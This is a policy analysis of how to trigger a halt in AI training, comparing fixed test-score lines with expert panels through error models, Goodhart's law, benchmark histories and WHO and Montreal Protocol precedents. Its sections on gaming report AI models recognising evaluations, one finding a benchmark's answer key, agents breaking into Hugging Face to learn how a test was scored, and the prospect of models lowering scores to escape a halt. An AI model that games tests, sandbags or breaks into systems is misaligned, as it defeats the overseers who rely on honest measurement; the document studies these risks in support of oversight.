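Grove and Meehl answer similar objections from clinicians. They argue that a formula developed in one clinic will lose some accuracy in another, but probably not enough to erase its lead over clinicians, provided nobody has a positive reason to think the new patients are extremely unlike the old ones. There often is such a reason with a new AI model. They also accept that it can be hard to decide which group a case belongs to. Comparing an unfinished model with others of similar size, others with similar scores, or earlier models from the same company might give a different probability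 each time.

A better answer is that a formula doesn't need to be fitted to data. Burgess simply counted factors, and the electroshock scale used weights chosen by judgment. Grove and Meehl suggest that clinics without a formula use the Delphi method to pool local experts' opinions into one. AI developers could do the same, and the resulting formula would at least be consistent.

But Burgess combined 21 facts and the electroshock scale combined 30, while a bright line uses one score. The meta-analysis did include rules that applied a fixed cut-off to a single measurement, but formulas that weighted several predictors did best. The research therefore supports a fixed index of many tests more strongly than a single bright line. It also cannot show where to put the line, and a rule with a badly chosen cut-off will make the same mistake every time.

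### Experts' record in forecasting AI

Experts have never seen an AI catastrophe, so the lack of a track record counts against a panel as well as a formula. Grove and Meehl write that "clinical experience is only a prestigious synonym for anecdotal evidence" when the person telling the anecdotes has a degree and a licence. Panel members also judge AI danger using a kind of formula in their heads, which nobody has checked.

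Experts' forecasts of AI progress are the closest thing to a track record for their judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, who included specialists in particular risks and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, on which the two groups did about equally well overall. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and superforecasters underestimated it more.

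The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

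That conclusion rests on a gap of about three problems, which is the difference between 14% and 33%. A commenter on the post points out that GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems in the hard set. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three.

The panel's next forecast of this kind also looked low within weeks. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that on May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Members of the public had predicted 3 hours, so expertise made little difference to this forecast.

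Other forecasters have done better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks but too low on companies' revenue growth. The survey was meant to track a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, so it may have attracted people who expected fast progress. If so, a panel's accuracy depends partly on who agrees to join it.

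These surveys asked experts to predict the next year's scores, while a halt panel would read the transcripts of a model that already exists, which is probably easier. The forecasts are more relevant when a panel has to decide before a run begins, because it must then predict what the finished model will be able to do. They also matter to anyone drafting a bright line, who may think a score is five years away when it is only one.

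### A simple model of the errors

A small calculation shows how accuracy and pressure trade off. Put danger on a scale where 0 is the level at which training should stop, and suppose a model truly stands at +1. A test and a panel each produce a reading of the model's position, and training halts if the reading is above 0. The reading has a random error, which follows a normal distribution. Gaming may also push the test's reading down, and pressure may do the same to the panel's. The chance of a missed crossing is then:

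P(missed crossing) = Φ(−(d − s)/σ)

Here d is the model's true position, s is how far gaming or pressure lowers the reading, and σ is the standard deviation of the random error. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a model below the danger level, the chance of a false halt is Φ((d − s)/σ).

Suppose σ is 1 for the test and 0.6 for the panel, which sees the test score and everything else:

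| Trigger | Missed crossings, model at +1 | False halts, model at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Test, no gaming | 16% | 16% |
| Test, gaming lowers the score by 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| Panel, no pressure | 5% | 5% |
| Panel, pressure lowers the reading by 0.6 | 25% | 0.4% |

Without gaming or pressure, the panel misses far fewer dangerous models than the test does and halts far fewer safe ones. Under moderate pressure, it misses more dangerous models than the ungamed test does and almost never halts a safe one, so a developer could truthfully say that the panel's halts were nearly always right.

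The panel and the test miss equally often when:

s(panel) = d − (σ(panel)/σ(test)) × (d − s(test))

For a model at +1 and an ungamed test, the break-even shift is 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. If pressure lowers the panel's reading by less than this, the panel misses fewer dangerous models than the test. If gaming lowers the test score by 0.5, the break-even shift rises to 0.7, so the panel can be the better trigger even under more pressure.

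The panel can withstand less pressure when a model is barely over the line. At +0.5, the break-even shift against an ungamed test is only 0.2. A model that improves gradually during training will pass through this range first, so even if a panel under pressure eventually stops the run, it is likely to do so late.

Greater accuracy also makes a more cautious line practical. To miss only about 2% of crossings at +1, the test would have to halt at any reading above −1, which would falsely halt half of all models at −1. The unpressured panel could match that miss rate by halting at readings above −0.2, and would falsely halt only 9% of those models. Moving the line can also cancel a known bias. If everyone knew that pressure lowered the panel's readings by exactly 0.6, the parties could have it halt at −0.6 and return to 5% for both missed crossings and false halts, but they can't correct this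 way for pressure of unknown size.

The most questionable assumption is that the panel's random error is smaller than the test's. In the clinical studies, the experts usually had extra information and still didn't beat the formula. If σ is 1 for both, the panel does worse whenever pressure exceeds gaming. A panel might do better than the clinical experts did because a single AI test is a cruder rule than most of the formulas that beat experts, and because experts can notice when the test breaks down.

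An error of 0.6 is also easy to reach in theory. Suppose five experts each have a random error as large as the test's, with a variance of 1, and share 0.2 of that variance because they read the same evidence. Averaging their judgments reduces only the other 0.8, so the panel's variance is 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36, a standard deviation of 0.6. If they share half of the variance, the standard deviation is 0.77 and missed crossings double to 10%.

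Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in the institute's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Averaging can therefore reduce a lot of disagreement, but it doesn't remove a mistake that every expert makes, and the low benchmark forecasts suggest that such mistakes are common. In the model, a shared tendency to underestimate AI would lower the panel's reading just as pressure does, even if every member were independent.

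### Replacing the assumed numbers

Part of the test's error can be measured. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol under its standard rule ran from 5 to 40 hours, which is three doublings. If the errors are roughly normal on that scale, one standard deviation is about 0.77 doublings, or 2.7 months of progress at the pace that the two-month proposal assumes. This includes only the random variation from METR's choice of tasks and attempts. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating changed the estimate by more than three of these standard deviations. Neither figure measures how closely the time horizon corresponds to danger.

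Researchers could measure the panel's error by giving the same file to several panels that don't communicate and seeing how far their readings differ. To find errors that all the panels share, they would need files with known answers. They could use files on older models, with the names removed, and ask each panel what the model would be able to do once people had found better ways to use it. Panel members might recognise a famous model, so the files would have to leave out some of the evidence that a real panel would see.

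To estimate the effect of pressure, researchers could also randomly assign experts to two groups, give both the same file, and tell one group that a finding of danger would halt a real run at a company that might later hire them. This would probably understate the pressure in a real case, where billions of dollars could be at stake. Comparing a developer's own findings with those of outsiders who saw the same evidence would be more realistic, but the two groups may also differ in skill. To estimate gaming, testers could compare the score a developer reports with the score outsiders get when they try their hardest to bring out the model's abilities.

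The biggest obstacle is the small number of cases. To distinguish with the usual statistical confidence between a trigger that misses 5% of models past the danger level and one that misses 16%, researchers would need roughly 120 models per trigger that are known to be past that level. They will have to use narrower questions with checkable answers, such as whether a model can break into a particular system, and assume that a panel or test that does well on those will also judge a model's overall danger well.

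## How test scores are gamed and go out of date

The calculation above assumed that gaming lowers a test score by a fixed amount. In practice, the amount depends on how closely the score tracks the danger, and scores usually track danger less closely once a lot depends on them.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply this idea, known as Goodhart's law, to exam results, hospital waiting times and AI benchmarks. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind it, each of which can weaken a trigger for halting training.

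*Regressional* Goodhart comes from random error. If M is the score, G the thing the regulator cares about and ε the error, then:

M = G + ε

Anyone who selects cases by the score M also selects for its error ε. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model, all slightly past the danger level at +0.5 on the earlier scale, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 1. Each version has a 31% chance of scoring below the line. If the errors are independent and the developer may continue with any version that passes, there is an 84% chance that at least one will pass, even without cheating. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this form seems the easiest to beat because a statistician can correct for the expected error, but that correction would require the developer to report every version it tested.

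*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when scores go beyond the range in which anyone has checked them. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than their makers designed them for. The proposed two-month line has this problem because it is far beyond METR's longest task.

*Causal* Goodhart happens when an intervention changes the score without changing the danger. Suppose an agreement requires a developer to lower a model's hacking score before training resumes, and the developer trains the model to refuse hacking requests. The score falls because the model refuses the test tasks, but it could still carry them out for someone who stole it and removed the refusals.

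*Adversarial* Goodhart requires an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with Campbell's law, which holds that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people corrupt it. They also cite a story from colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. With a halt line, a developer that wants to keep training may be such an agent, and so may the model.

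Only the adversarial kind requires bad faith, so an inspector who finds no cheating has not shown that the line still works.

### When developers want low scores

Developers normally want high scores and advertise them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces that the model "saturates" both FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3. A halt line reverses this incentive on the official test, because a developer that must stop training at 80% would much rather score 79%.

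A developer can keep a score down by making a weak effort at testing, for instance by using a poor harness. It can also split a system into parts that each stay under the line, or run the test before the stage of training that adds the most ability.

Weak effort is hard to tell from an honest mistake, such as the harness settings that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Splitting work among AI agents matters because they can do more together than alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack reached milestones as a group that none could have reached individually. A bright line applied to one agent at a time would miss what the group can do.

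Developers' commercial interest in high scores works against all three. A developer that needs customers cannot easily let its model look weak on every public test, so a large gap between the abilities it advertises and its official score would be a good reason to investigate. Developers don't have this incentive for models they keep for their own use, which may be the models that matter most.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-documented parallel. The company sold about 11 million cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. The cars met a precise legal limit in the laboratory, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides allowed, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and Volkswagen admitted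 the deception in September 2015. The European Union has since added a road test to the laboratory one.

### The model as a party to the test

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The term describes a model's behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness.

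In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) measured how often a model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the increase followed capability training that included no training against scheming (secretly pursuing other goals). In a separate study, OpenAI found that such reasoning also became more common during capability training of o3 and newer models. At Anthropic, the equivalent rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over training. The companies used different tests, so their percentages are not comparable.

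A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked 12 models directly whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation (413 did) or from real use (333 did). Its main measure is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.50. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. This shows that models can often recognise tests when asked, but gives little evidence of how often they consider the question unprompted. The measurement is also sensitive to which model wrote the real-use transcript, which accounted for 11% of the variation in the answers.

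If a model recognises that it is being tested, this matters for a halt trigger only when it changes the result, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites one team that found little effect on benchmark behaviour in openly available reasoning models, and another that found awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more harmful requests. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI and Apollo experiments in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert behaviour. Most of this work is about how well models behave, with much less on capability scores.

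In the best-known case of gaming on a capability test, Claude Opus 4.6 raised its score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, by working out which benchmark the questions came from, finding the answer key and using it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set adversarial Goodhart aside because the models in its experiments were not powerful enough to manipulate a measure, but it warned that later models might be. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given an impossible task, and many were already confident that no legitimate solution existed. Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI, concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. They inferred this motive largely from the agents' written reasoning, which is fairly direct but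 imperfect evidence.

Those agents were trying to pass, which would raise a score and, if anything, cause a false halt. A model that had learned in training to avoid halts could use the same knowledge to lower its score. There is no published case of a model doing this to escape a halt, but no developer has yet trained a model under a bright line.

### What a low score can prove

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use as:

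ED = P(test) − P(use)

P is the average rate of some behaviour, such as breaking into a system successfully. Suppose training must halt at a score of 50%, and two models both score 40%. One also succeeds 40% of the time in real use, so its ED is zero. The other succeeds 60% of the time in real use, so its ED is −20 percentage points and its training should have halted. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot distinguish such models, however many times testers repeat the test. Testers would have to compare each model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in real use.

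A bright-line test score is more trustworthy when it halts training than when it allows training to continue. If a model breaks into a well-defended system during a test without cheating, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognised the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability or may not have tried.

### Secret tests, outside testers and unlike measures

Keeping the questions secret prevents a developer from training on them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, before the test's revision in June 2026, had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, withheld the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, so there is no sign that access helped. But each of the 20 withheld problems is worth five percentage points,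 so the comparison would not reveal a small advantage.

Test questions are hard to keep secret because a model usually runs on its developer's computers, and the questions pass through them. Epoch AI ran one Chinese model on another company's servers to protect its questions. Secrecy also doesn't prevent evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested, because a model can recognise the style of a test it has never seen.

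Another option is to write new questions for each round. OpenAI worried that Astra's exposure to old software flaws had affected its results on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, so it built a new version from recent flaws. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog. Some of the drop may be because Astra could no longer rely on memory, and some may be because the recent flaws were harder to exploit. A 50% threshold would halt training if applied to the original test but not if applied to the new one.

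Outside testers have less reason than a model's developer to want a low score. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own metrics instead of checking the ones a company has chosen, and that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. But outsiders may get a low score because they know the model less well than its developer does, as ARC Prize did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

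If the trigger uses several dissimilar measures, a developer trying to avoid a halt has to lower all of them at once. One trick is unlikely to work on a hacking test, a record of real software flaws found and a measure of prediction error, because they have little in common. But dissimilar measures can also rank models differently when nobody is gaming them. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index of capability, at 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, at 164 to 167. If developers could choose the measure, each would choose the one on which its own model looked weakest. Adding tests helps less against a model that recognises tests in general, because all the scores are then wrong in the same direction.

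### A panel that reads the same scores

A panel that relies on a gamed score takes on the score's error in proportion to the weight it gives the score. In the earlier model, an unpressured panel missed 5% of models at +1, and gaming lowered the test score by 0.5. If the score makes up 80% of the panel's reading, gaming lowers that reading by 0.4 and the panel misses 16%. The gamed test alone still does worse, missing 31%, but the panel has lost most of its advantage without anyone pressuring its members.

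The panel can recover some of this with another kind of evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic looked inside its models and found signs that they recognized they were being tested on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding. The rate was under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. A panel that saw these figures would know to distrust a low score. It could also look at what the developer's own staff use the model for, much as the West Virginia researchers tested the cars on the road.

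For some dangers, test results can't be compared with behavior in ordinary use. Nobody legitimately deploys a model to build a biological weapon, so it can be observed trying only in a test. The panel would then have little evidence for judging how much the score had dropped because the model recognized it was being tested.

### How long three benchmarks lasted

Even a test that nobody games becomes less useful with time. Three well-known benchmarks lasted between less than six months and about a year and a half:

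| Benchmark | Released | What ended its usefulness | Lifetime | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | AI had solved every problem at least once by September 2026 | 14 months | 19 of 50 problems (38%) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026, but 62.7% with the Standard harness | Under 6 months with the better harness | No public audit known |
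| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI declared in February 2026 that it no longer measured coding ability well | 18 months | At least 59.4% of the 138 problems audited |

The rapid rise in scores is easiest to see in FrontierMath Tier 4. Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, although connection failures affected a sixth of its attempts. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in 2026, and Astra then scored 98% on a corrected set. On September 12, 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra had solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch AI considered the test saturated. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, where the best model scored below 1% when ARC Prize released the test.

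Epoch AI changed the test repeatedly during those 14 months. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it raised the limit on how much text a model could process tenfold in November 2025, because models kept reaching it. In January 2026 it found that a faulty grader had marked correct answers wrong, and raised several models' scores. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The final count in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* was 42%. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven.

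These changes were sensible. But if the score had been a halt trigger, a group whose test OpenAI had funded would have been deciding, with each change, whether someone's training continued.

Errors in a test can also make a threshold impossible to reach. If the right answer was marked wrong on all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored 62% on the original set, and a threshold of 70% would never have halted training.

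OpenAI audited only 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138, or about 16% of the full set, had test cases that reject correct solutions, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only 84%. These faulty tests remained even though OpenAI had paid software developers to screen the problems before release, which is what "Verified" refers to. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

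### Saturated tests and misplaced lines

A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. A saturated test can still serve as a bright line. If 60% on Tier 4 marked the danger level, Astra's 98% would be a clear reason to halt, and it wouldn't matter that a better model could score only two points more. Saturation is a problem when the parties want to set a second, higher line or measure how far past the first one a model has gone.

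A threshold score can also become outdated while the test itself remains accurate. If safeguards improve, a score that was once alarming may become acceptable, and the old threshold would halt training unnecessarily. Developers may also find ways to get more out of a model with the same score, as they have with log-perplexity, so the old threshold would fail to stop training that has become dangerous.

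Compute limits go out of date in a predictable direction. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose the amount halves every eight months. To keep permitting the same ability, a limit that starts at T₀ would have to fall after t months to:

T(t) = T₀ × 2^(−t/8)

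A limit left at 10²⁵ operations would, after two years, permit a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁵ when the parties signed.

When a test saturates, the parties have to replace it and find the score on the new test that matches the old threshold. They can do this if several models score in the middle of both tests, but they can't do it with the newest mathematics test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) assembled 68 unsolved problems and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each problem. Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. A model can therefore score near the top of one test and near the bottom of its replacement, with no overlapping range for comparing the two.

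Epoch AI advises designers of new benchmarks to give up at least one of four conveniences: a text-only format, quick completion, easy grading, and human experts who still outperform the models. Giving up any of these has a drawback for a halt trigger. For example, a test that takes weeks delays the result, and one that is hard to grade requires judges.

### Ways to move a line

The parties could write a schedule for changing the limits into the agreement. A compute limit might fall by a fixed percentage each month as algorithms improve, or rise slightly every day so that the end of a pause doesn't cause a sudden jump in capability. Because the changes are automatic, there is no decision-maker to lobby, and developers can plan around them. But the schedule depends on a forecast, and experts' forecasts of AI benchmark scores have often been too low. The drafters use their judgment to set the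 schedule, and someone has to use judgment again when a party finds that it is wrong and asks for an exception. An expiry date limits the damage from a bad schedule because the parties have to justify it again, even if nobody has challenged it.

An expert board can respond to events. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest convening one regularly to revise a compute limit. The board would use a broad set of capability tests and lower the limit whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. This makes the revision more mechanical, but the board still chooses the tests and the size of the safety margin. Similarly, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update the Act's compute threshold without new legislation, although the European Parliament and national governments can object. The agreement could restrain a board by limiting how far it may move a threshold at once, requiring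 it to publish its reasons, and delaying any relaxation.

A vote of the parties has the most authority because those who must obey the line have agreed to it. But the parties also have the most to gain from moving the line, since the party in the lead wants it higher and its rivals want it lower. Requiring a larger majority to loosen the line than to tighten it restrains the leader but makes it easier for rivals to hold a competitor back.

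### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combines expert panels with a binding vote. The parties must review its limits at least every four years, using the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Three standing panels prepare reports for them, one on the science of the ozone layer, one on environmental effects, and one on technology and costs. The panels advise the parties but cannot change a limit.

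The parties can then adopt an adjustment, which tightens or loosens the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. Anyone proposing one must circulate it six months before the meeting. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided this includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice. National parliaments don't have to ratify it.

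Reports from expert panels let the parties to the Montreal Protocol update its limits as the science advanced. The original treaty would only have halved the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of chemicals it covered, by the end of the 1990s. The first panels reported in 1989, and in 1990 the parties agreed to end production almost entirely by 2000. In 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to the start of 1996.

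Several rules restrict the parties' discretion. They must commission expert reports before a review, so they can't easily claim ignorance. They can change the numbers by adjustment, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The notice period also stops a majority from surprising anyone.

An AI agreement could copy the division of labour, but it would need a faster timetable, because an adjustment takes about a year from proposal to effect. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months, as the two-month proposal assumes, they would grow about elevenfold in that year. ARC-AGI-3 could have been released and nearly exhausted twice in the same time. The notice periods would have to shrink to weeks, which would give the experts less time to check their work and the parties less time to object.

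The distinction between adjusting a number and adding a chemical also fits AI poorly. CFCs remain the same chemicals, so the parties could keep one list and revise the figures. An AI agreement would have to replace its tests every year or two, and a new test can move the line as much as a new number can. If replacing a test required ratification, the line would go out of date while parliaments debated the replacement. A board that could replace the test on its own could loosen the line without appearing to. One safeguard would be to run both tests where their ranges overlap and publish which past models each would have halted.

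The ozone parties could also check countries' reports against the atmosphere, where instruments on the other side of the world could detect emissions even if the reports were false. Countries had reported almost no production of one chemical, CFC-11, since 2010, but in 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported from atmospheric measurements that emissions had been rising for several years. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. A board revising an AI line has no such independent measurement, so it depends on evidence from inside the companies whose training the line would halt.

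The agreement must state what happens if whoever has the power to change the threshold does nothing. If the old threshold stays in force, a developer that benefits from an outdated test can keep that test in use by prolonging the argument over its replacement. If the threshold instead expires on a fixed date and no larger training run may start until the parties agree on a new one, delay would hurt that developer. But rivals who are behind would then have a reason to delay.

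## What fixed triggers and expert committees did in public health, banking and drug trials

Neither fixed test scores nor expert judgment has a track record as a trigger for halting AI training, but public health authorities, bank supervisors, medical researchers and stock exchanges have used similar triggers for decades. Their records help show when committees act slowly, when fixed thresholds trigger action late, and what makes either approach work.

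### The World Health Organization's emergency committees

The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, relies on judgment. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty revised in 2005, its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated international response. None of these criteria has a numerical threshold. The director-general normally convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts, hears its advice and then decides. A declaration is meant to bring money, staff and political attention, but countries are free to ignore the recommendations that come with it.

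WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on March 23, 2014, and declared an international emergency on August 8, 138 days later. Nearly all of that delay came before its expert committee met on August 6 and 7 and agreed unanimously that the outbreak was an emergency (WHO, 2014). By then countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths.

Missing evidence explains part of the first ten weeks. *Emails*, an Associated Press investigation based on internal WHO documents (Cheng and Satter, 2015), reports that Guinea's health ministry shared only confirmed cases and deaths, and that field teams kept finding patients with no known link to earlier ones. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small. On May 19, Guinea's health minister told WHO's annual assembly that five of the country's six centres of intense transmission were coming under control (WHO, 2015). But WHO did not change course in response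 to some of the evidence it did have. In mid-April, one of its own Ebola specialists had called the known cases "the tip of an iceberg" and asked for experienced responders.

By early June, a lack of evidence was a much weaker reason to wait, because the outbreak had become the largest on record. Senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency, and their proposal reached headquarters on June 4. A department head in Geneva replied the next day that a declaration wouldn't help control the disease and might harm the countries involved. On June 10, senior officials warned the director-general, Margaret Chan, in a memo that cases might soon appear in three more countries. They also advised her that declaring an emergency, or even convening the committee, "could be seen as a hostile act". The declaration came 65 days after the proposal reached Geneva.

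A WHO spokeswoman said that political considerations played no role and that people had misread the leaked documents, according to CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*. In its own history, WHO argues that until an infected traveller flew to Lagos on July 20, the three affected countries behaved like a single region, with little sign that the disease would spread beyond it. This is hard to reconcile with the June 10 memo, which predicted that kind of spread.

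The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts WHO appointed to review its response, called the delays "unjustifiable". It blamed unreliable data and the affected countries' initial denials, but also WHO's reluctance to challenge governments, its worry about their economies, and the criticism it had received for declaring a swine flu emergency in 2009. It did not say how many days of delay each cause accounted for. A second independent panel, which Harvard helped to organise, was harsher. One of its members called the delay WHO's "most egregious failure" in Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response* (2015).

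The fear of side effects was reasonable. Nearly a quarter of WHO's member states restricted travel or trade more than WHO recommended, which made it harder to bring staff and supplies into the affected countries. Officials hesitated partly because they could not control the consequences of a declaration. An AI agreement could avoid some of this hesitation by fixing the consequences of a finding in advance.

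WHO could also have convened the committee without committing to an emergency declaration. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) points out that Chan had convened a committee on MERS, another viral disease, nine times without declaring an emergency. Those meetings kept the disease on governments' agendas and produced guidance.

### The split committee of January 2020

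WHO convened its committee about three weeks after learning of the new coronavirus outbreak in Wuhan. The members disagreed about whether to declare an emergency on January 22, 2020, and again the next day. By then China had confirmed 557 cases and 17 deaths. WHO (2020) records that several members thought it was too early for a declaration, "given its restrictive and binary nature". The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert and offered to meet again in about ten days.

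The committee met on January 30 and agreed that the outbreak now qualified as an emergency, and WHO declared one that day. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020) lists 7,711 confirmed cases in China and 83 in 18 other countries. China's count had risen almost fourteenfold in a week, although some of the increase probably came from wider testing.

Missing evidence and disagreement both contributed to these eight days. On January 23, nobody knew how easily the virus spread between people, and by January 30 it had spread between people in three countries outside China. But Tandon (2021) reports that an independent panel that reviewed the response later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by January 22. The committee's members had seen the same figures and disagreed about whether they were enough. A numerical criterion would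 have settled that disagreement, though someone would have had to choose it before knowing anything about the virus.

The reviewers also doubted that the eight days made much difference. Countries did so little after the declaration that "we might still have ended up in the same place", according to Medical Xpress (2021).

The WHO's director-general can declare an emergency without the support of his expert committee. In July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over mpox although nine committee members had advised against it and six in favour. In May 2026, he declared one over Ebola before convening a committee. He said no director-general had done this before, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). TimesLIVE's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern* (2026) reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 8 confirmed and 246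 suspected cases at the time, and Uganda had 2 confirmed cases.

The outcome shows that a fast trigger can achieve little by itself. Uganda had detected no new cases since July 16, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), published in late August. But the epidemic kept growing in Congo, where there was fighting in the worst-affected area and no approved vaccine for this type of Ebola. WHO (2026) put the total in mid-November at more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. Halting a training run should be easier than containing an epidemic, because a developer can stop its own computers. The WHO cases are therefore better evidence about how quickly experts reach a finding than about what happens afterwards.

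### Why committees wait

A committee can lose time because nobody notices the danger, nobody convenes the committee, its members disagree, or nobody acts on its finding. In these two cases, disagreement caused a delay of eight days at most, while the failure to convene a committee on Ebola caused a delay of months. Critics of expert panels are usually concerned about disagreement.

Disagreement can still last much longer than it did in 2020, since waiting for more evidence often looks reasonable. Suppose a panel thinks there is a probability p that a model is past the danger level. Waiting another week does harm H if it is. Halting now costs C if it isn't, and there is a probability q that a week's further testing would clear a safe model and avoid that cost. Waiting is better when:

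p × H < (1 − p) × q × C

With p at 20%, q at 50%, and H and C both equal to 1, waiting has an expected harm of 0.2 and an expected benefit of 0.4, so the panel should wait. Each week that passes without the tests clearing the model should make the panel more worried. Assuming that the tests never clear a dangerous model, p rises to 33% after one such week and 50% after two. Waiting breaks even after the first week, and the panel should halt the run after the second. A panel can wait indefinitely if it keeps expecting clearer evidence next week and ignores that none has come so far.

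Fear of blame also encourages delay. After swine flu turned out milder than many had feared, critics could call the emergency declaration unnecessary. People who halt a training run that would have been harmless may face similar criticism, and they can rarely prove the danger was real.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the danger grows. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months, as the two-month proposal assumes, a developer that kept training at the usual pace would extend its model's horizon by about 5% in eight days, about 50% in 65 days and almost 150% in 138 days. Eight days of argument would be tolerable if the danger grew gradually, but not if agents were already breaking into other companies' systems. A developer can also pause a run while experts deliberate, which nobody can do with an epidemic. The developer would then bear the burden of the delay.

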